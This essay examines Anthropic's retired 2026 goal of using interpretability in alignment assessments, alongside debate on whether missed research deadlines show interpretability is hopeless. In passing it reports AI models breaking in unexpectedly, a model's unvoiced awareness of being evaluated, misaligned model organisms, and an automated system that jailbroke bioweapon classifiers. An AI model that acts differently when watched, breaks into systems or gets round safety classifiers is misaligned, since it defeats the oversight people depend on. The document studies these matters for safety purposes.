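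The other half concerned alignment assessments. Anthropic would examine Claude's behaviour and tendencies, judge whether they fitted the spirit of the constitution, and publish its findings. It would do this before releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report, and within a reasonable time after starting to use certain powerful models internally.

As part of this goal, Anthropic wrote that it "will ensure" that the assessments use interpretability as well as other techniques, which anyone can check by reading a published assessment. It committed less firmly to results, writing that it "will aim to use" interpretability in a way that produces "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic didn't say how much signal would be meaningful or how it would measure it.

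Anthropic also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its alignment arguments, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. This would probably include testing the assessments on models deliberately trained to be misaligned (called "model organisms") and designed to be difficult for the auditors.

Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the parts of the assessment goal that did not involve interpretability, and moderately confident about the parts that did. Its stated worry about interpretability was that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time left before release. It also warned that its red-teaming so far had been limited and that it would need to do more before calling the work thorough.

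In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described its interpretability investigations as "exploratory" and used them as only one of several reasons to think that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine its assessment. Under the goal, the company had a little over seven months to make such investigations a regular source of evidence.

Anthropic amended the goal once, on 10 July. Originally, Anthropic had 90 days after a relevant internal update to update the public constitution. Under the new wording, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the new version of the constitution, which could be later. Anthropic called this a clarification and did not change the wording on interpretability.

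### When a second test adds something

An interpretability tool can find real problems and still add nothing, if behavioural tests would have found the same ones. What matters is how it performs on models that have already passed those tests. Suppose that 1% of such models are misaligned anyway, and that an interpretability check gives a clean result for 95% of the sound ones. If it also gives a clean result for 95% of the misaligned ones, its result is worthless, and the risk stays at 1% whatever it shows. If it clears only 60% of the misaligned ones, a clean result lowers the risk to

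0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0063,

or about 0.6%, and a warning raises it to about 7.5%.

Researchers can't measure that 60% on ordinary models because they don't know which ones are misaligned, but they can estimate it with model organisms that behave well enough to pass the behavioural tests. The exercises with misaligned models on Anthropic's list were therefore the obvious way to find out whether interpretability was adding anything.

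### The update of 19 October

Anthropic reported on the goal eighteen days after the target date.

| What Anthropic had set out to do | What it reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | It had done so | Met |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | It ran the check, which found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and no longer runs it routinely | Tried, then dropped |
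| Assess whether Claude's behaviour fits the constitution | This is a core metric, which it reports for every model it assesses | Met |
| Use interpretability in the assessments | Evidence from interpretability appears in all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | Met |
| Get meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods | Interpretability has become "an important part" of the assessments | No direct answer |
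| Thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments | It had done this with model organisms, but "not as extensively as we had intended" | Fell short |
| Audit certain internal models within a reasonable time | Not mentioned | Unclear |

The worry about speed seems to have been unfounded, at least for recent models, since Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases a model. The only shortfall Anthropic admitted was in red-teaming, which on a natural reading belongs to the part it had been highly confident about. The August 2026 Risk Report suggests that this work could support only a weak conclusion. In that report, Anthropic used its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" to conclude only that severe, pervasive misalignment it did not know about was "somewhat unlikely".

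The update does not directly state whether interpretability added meaningful signal. Its inclusion in every system card shows that Anthropic uses it, and "important" is the company's opinion of it. Stronger evidence that it helped comes from Opus 4.6, where it revealed unvoiced evaluation awareness that auditors could hardly have learned about from the model's outputs. If one such finding counts as meaningful signal, Anthropic achieved its aim. But the finding doesn't show how often interpretability would catch a misaligned model that had passed all other checks, and Anthropic did not give a figure.

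Anthropic did test whether its check on training data added anything to its existing reviews. It found that the check contributed nothing extra and stopped running it routinely. This is sensible, although a check that flags nothing may be failing to detect problems rather than duplicating other reviews, and Anthropic didn't mention planting bad data to find out. Publishing the same kind of comparison for interpretability would have done much to settle the matter.

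After the break-ins, which it had not foreseen in its assessments, Anthropic added direct tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In September it still found it challenging to identify the most concerning behaviours reliably before release. The tests it described are behavioural, so they improve the assessments but do not show what interpretability contributes.

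### Retired without a grade

Anthropic then retired the goal "in its current form" while it reflects on which goals are most effective for alignment, and said it would publish more of its thinking. It gave a fairly candid account of the goal's parts but did not say whether the goal as a whole was met or missed, which is odd for a company that had undertaken to grade its progress openly. Of the five goals in the archive, this is the only one that Anthropic does not treat as completed.

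Anthropic did not replace it with a new alignment goal. On the same day it added two policy goals, due on 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027, but the Roadmap's "Alignment" section now contains only the retirement notice and a plan to keep updating the public constitution.

Anthropic has kept some less specific plans. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by then. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it also plans assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for that stage. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). But according to a footnote, that part of the policy only summarises plans made elsewhere, and the most specific of them was the goal Anthropic had just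 retired.

It is unclear whether this was the kind of retreat that Anthropic had said it would strive to avoid. Anthropic had admitted doing less red-teaming than it intended, which looks like trouble with execution. But its audits had given no warning of its models' break-ins, so it could reasonably have doubted that more audits of the same kind were the right target. The next Risk Report should help clarify this, because Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss changes to the Roadmap there. That report is due by the end of February 2027, counting six months from the August report.

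### The red-teaming goal

Anthropic had stated the same moderate confidence in another Roadmap goal, which was to find ways around its own safeguards. For that goal, however, it named a group to compete against, the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays for jailbreaks.

The company built an automated system and tested it on the eight questions from its bounties, against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

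The 24 results aren't independent, because the same eight questions recur three times. But if the system and the best human had been evenly matched, the system would have beaten the human on all eight questions only about once in 256 tries, so luck is a poor explanation.

The goal was somewhat imprecise. It originally covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic reported covers only biological ones. The formal test was whether Anthropic's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty hunters, and Anthropic judged this itself. It planned to publish a longer account, which should explain whether the system had learned from earlier human submissions. Even so, a reader could tell in February that Anthropic would have a hard time declaring success if the bounty hunters kept finding better jailbreaks than the system did.

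Audits suit this kind of contest as well as jailbreaks do, because testers can see whether an auditor has found a planted flaw, just as they can see whether a jailbreak has worked. Anthropic could have written that two teams would audit the same 24 misaligned models, one with interpretability tools and one without, and that the team with the tools would find more of the flaws. Suppose only one team found the flaw in each of ten models, and the team with the tools found nine of those ten flaws. If the tools made no difference, a result at least that lopsided in their favour would happen about 1% of the time.

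Sheshadri and colleagues had made much the same comparison with versions of Llama, and white-box tools barely helped on average. Running the test on Claude would have risked the same result. That risk may be a reason to avoid writing the goal that way, but it is also why the goal would have been informative.

### Anthropic as its own examiner

Critics had objected to this arrangement from the start. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Much of it asks developers to make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic would presumably decide whether its own argument was strong, and that a company that badly wants to convince itself always can. He thought some details of the Roadmap were good, but that so much flexibility left outsiders little to rely on except trust.

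The argument resumed in October 2026, a few days after the retirement. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3 of the policy in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, because the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei replied at length. Amodei accepted that Anthropic had handled some of the nine badly, but defended the changes to the policy as necessary flexibility.

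There is a good case for flexible research goals. A team can't know in February which methods will look promising in October, and a binding promise might keep it working on the wrong ones. Harsh penalties for failure also give a company a reason to describe failure as success. Mowshowitz relays a version of this argument from Holden Karnofsky, who thinks Risk Reports are more likely to be honest because no conclusion in them automatically blocks a release. Mowshowitz agrees with that but doubts that Anthropic will be under as much pressure with the new policy as it was with the old one.

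The October update is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, because Anthropic disclosed that it had done less red-teaming than it intended, which outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering. But a goal can be flexible and still specify a comparison, as the red-teaming goal did. Amodei's defence explains why Anthropic should be free to drop a goal, but not why the interpretability goal was so hard to assess.

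Outside reviewers could do some of the assessment. On 20 October, the day after the retirement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text, but they could not examine evidence that the company had left out.

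METR had much more access for its next review, on the automation of AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An examiner with that kind of access could ask to see what each alignment assessment would have concluded without interpretability.

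Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require anyone outside the company to assess whether it met the October goal. External reviewers assess the Risk Reports, but the policy requires a full review only in certain circumstances. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this check focuses on compliance rather than substantive outcomes. The third party could confirm that Anthropic had published an update on the goal without considering whether the company had learned anything new from interpretability.

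## What a missed research deadline shows

Anthropic retired its October goal without saying whether it had met it, and OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team more than three years before the team's deadline. Until someone explains these events, they are weak evidence that nobody will ever verify alignment by looking inside a model, because teams also miss deadlines on achievable work. A skeptic who draws that conclusion may still be right.

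### Four explanations for a miss

The most worrying explanation for a missed deadline is that the problem is harder than researchers thought. The attempt to list every feature fits this explanation, because Anthropic's researchers got their method to work on a large model but estimated that it had missed about 99% of the features.

A missed deadline can also mean only that the schedule was too short. If so, progress should continue after the deadline, and somebody should eventually finish the work.

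Sometimes an organisation moves its effort elsewhere, and what this shows depends on its reasons. OpenAI's team lost its leaders and reportedly never received its promised compute, neither of which is much evidence about neural networks. Google DeepMind's team changed course partly because its experiments had gone badly, which is some evidence that its original aim was hard. But Nanda wrote that the team couldn't rule out success on more ambitious goals with enough time and investment.

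Finally, a leader may set a goal to rally people without expecting to meet it on time. Anthropic publishes goals partly to get its departments to work together, and Amodei announced its 2027 goal in an essay about how urgent interpretability was. If a goal was set for this reason, missing it is no surprise, but nobody should have counted on having the tools by that date.

### How late feasible work tends to be

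The planning fallacy is people's tendency to believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the records ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the 37 met their own prediction. The students had also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it could, and just over half missed that date too.

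The students took 64% longer than they had predicted, which doesn't mean that an honours thesis is impossible. On the strict reading of the deadline Amodei set in April 2025, Anthropic has until January 2027 to reach its goal. If the work took 64% longer than that, the company would reach it around January 2028. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in interpretability, where the delay could easily be much longer because nobody has done the task before.

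Professional researchers also fall behind on familiar tasks. *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* covers 388 publicly funded medical trials. Only 53% recruited as many patients as they originally planned, and a third extended their recruitment period. Thirty percent of the trials revised their targets, mostly downwards, and 63% of all the trials met their final targets.

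Buehler and colleagues found that people tend to blame their earlier misses on outside causes that were temporary and specific to the occasion, which lets them stay optimistic about the next project. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when an organisation says it missed a goal because other work came up, though other work does cause delays. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) point out in *Backward planning* that people are worse at predicting when they will finish a task than how long they will spend working on it, because the finishing date also depends on interruptions and competing demands. For instance, Anthropic's interpretability team has had to do unplanned work helping to investigate break-ins.

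One remedy is to base the prediction on how long comparable projects took. When Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience to the current task, the optimism disappeared. However, Wiese and colleagues warn that this works best in the relatively rare cases where comparable projects are easy to identify. Nobody has yet verified a large model's alignment by examining its internals, so interpretability researchers have no finishing times on which to base a prediction.

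### What one miss is worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a missed deadline should change someone's mind. For example, someone might start at even odds that the problem is intractable, meaning that nobody can verify alignment from a model's internals however long they try. The example also assumes that a team has a 0.95 chance of missing its deadline if the problem is intractable. The remaining 0.05 allows for a goal that turns out to be easier than full verification.

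Suppose also that the team has a 0.6 chance of missing even if the problem is tractable. That is between the 47% of medical trials that missed their original target and the 70% of students who missed their own prediction. After a miss, the probability that the problem is intractable is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

A miss raises the estimate only from 50% to about 61%. Meeting the deadline would change the estimate much more, lowering it to about 11%. Seven independent misses in a row would raise it from 50% to more than 95%, but interpretability teams share methods and staff, so seven misses in this field would raise it less.

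The result depends heavily on how likely a team is to miss when the problem can be solved.

| Circumstances | Chance of a miss if intractable | Chance of a miss if tractable | Estimate after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team nearly always finishes feasible work on time | 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% |
| The example above | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% |
| The same, plus a 50% chance that the employer drops the project for unrelated reasons | 0.975 | 0.80 | 55% |
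| Success needs a breakthrough that could come at any time | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |

If an outsider knows that the employer dropped the project for unrelated reasons, the miss shouldn't change the estimate at all.

How badly a team misses a deadline can matter more than whether it misses. Suppose the 0.6 chance of a miss on a solvable problem consists of a 0.4 chance of a narrow miss and a 0.2 chance of a wide one, while the 0.95 chance on an impossible problem consists of 0.15 and 0.8. A wide miss then raises the estimated probability that the problem is impossible from 50% to 80%, while a narrow miss lowers it to about 27%, because a team working on an impossible problem seldom comes close.

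A goal needs a measurable threshold for anyone to tell a narrow miss from a wide one. If the goal is vague, the team can nearly always claim partial success. Suppose an observer thinks the problem is 50% likely to be intractable, and the team would claim partial success with probability 0.95 if the problem is tractable and 0.9 if it isn't. That claim would lower the observer's estimate only to 49%. An admission of outright failure would raise it to 67%, but this team would rarely make one. Anthropic's aim of getting "meaningful signal" from interpretability was vague in this way, and outsiders learned little about the problem when the company retired the aim.

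### Hendrycks on a failure he expected

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, already thought interpretability was much more likely to fail than succeed. He says he left it out of an earlier agenda for safety research because he doubted it would work, and he called Google DeepMind's change of course entirely foreseeable. Seven months before DeepMind announced that change, he and Laura Hiscott had made the full case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

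Some critics of interpretability research argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would hardly need to be so big. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

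They also describe several disappointing results. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's decision, hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that did one task, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

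Hendrycks's prediction was more than a hunch, because this record is the kind of evidence that researchers who study the planning fallacy recommend using. But anyone who simply expected researchers to be late would also have predicted disappointment. Olah himself warned in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability "may very well not succeed in time to matter". Outsiders' predictions are also biased. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when somebody else would finish a task, people overestimated how long it would take.

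The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against an answer to one question. For example, "The model recognised this test" is short and can be true even if it predicts nothing else about the model. Anthropic's steering experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a narrow question like this.

That experiment is also similar to the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out what each part does. This still involves examining a model's internals, so if they are right, the missed goals are evidence against explaining a network piece by piece, but much weaker evidence against using its internals to check it.

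### Ngo on science that nobody can schedule

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Google DeepMind's announcement. Ngo thinks choosing projects by their expected payoff steers people away from the most important discoveries, which tend to come from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

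Ngo separates engineering, which improves models by whatever means work, from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more science partly because, if it succeeds, people will *know in advance* that they have solved the problem. He thinks engineering might also reduce the risk, but only if people get lucky.

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from the kind of work Ngo calls engineering. He listed several methods, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, that he thinks could prevent a catastrophe. Nanda agreed that small steps could add up to major reductions in risk, though he didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. He wanted some researchers to keep doing basic science, but advised most of them to check for signs of progress after a couple of weeks.

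Shah conceded that these methods might work without anyone being able to know beforehand that they would. His answer is a good one if developers only need to make a catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't give them a way to verify that a model is safe before they release it.

Ngo's view corresponds to the last row of the table, where success depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time. In that case, we learn almost nothing from a missed deadline, and researchers such as Leo Gao, who still want to reverse-engineer whole networks, have little reason to stop. But the same argument would also justify continuing a hopeless project. Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, since they are famous for succeeding and nobody cites the equally curious people who found nothing. Hendrycks and Hiscott chose their examples to illustrate failure, which creates the opposite bias. Even if a breakthrough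 does come, a theory that arrives in 2040 won't help a developer decide whether to release a model in 2027.

### What Anthropic said it would do about bad news

Anthropic had considered the possibility of failure well before it set these goals. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely good enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, alignment is achievable but takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm". If the situation were nearly that bad, the response might instead be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

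Olah commented at the time that views inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread over these possibilities. He called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". He later drew the difficulty of alignment as a scale, with increasing levels marked by the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues that the evidence so far hasn't ruled out the Apollo level of difficulty. The misbehaviour seen by then was easy to detect, so fixing it didn't show that people could fix misbehaviour a model hides well. Hubinger wants to use interpretability for those cases, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

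Others doubt that even the lower levels of difficulty are safe. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people would probably still die at that level unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. *How hard a problem is alignment* points out that steam engines worked fairly well for a long time but often exploded, and predicts that researchers will very likely not finish in time. But a very difficult project can still finish on time, as Apollo did when it put people on the Moon before its deadline.

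A missed interpretability goal doesn't show that the pessimistic scenario is true, because alignment could turn out to be easy even if nobody can verify it by examining a model's internals. Anthropic wanted interpretability largely to find out which scenario it was in. The company thought that telling an aligned model from one that was very good at pretending to be aligned was nearly impossible by other means and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. If interpretability fails, Anthropic loses its best way of finding out which scenario it is in.

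But Anthropic also wrote that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Under this rule, it makes little difference whether a miss moves the estimate to 61% or to 90%, because the company has to stay cautious until it has good evidence of safety. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace fits the rule, although the state of interpretability wasn't his main reason. The rule is weak because Anthropic never said how much evidence would be sufficient, or by when interpretability had to supply it. Anthropic could therefore miss or retire one goal after another, keep building more capable models, and still say it was following the rule.
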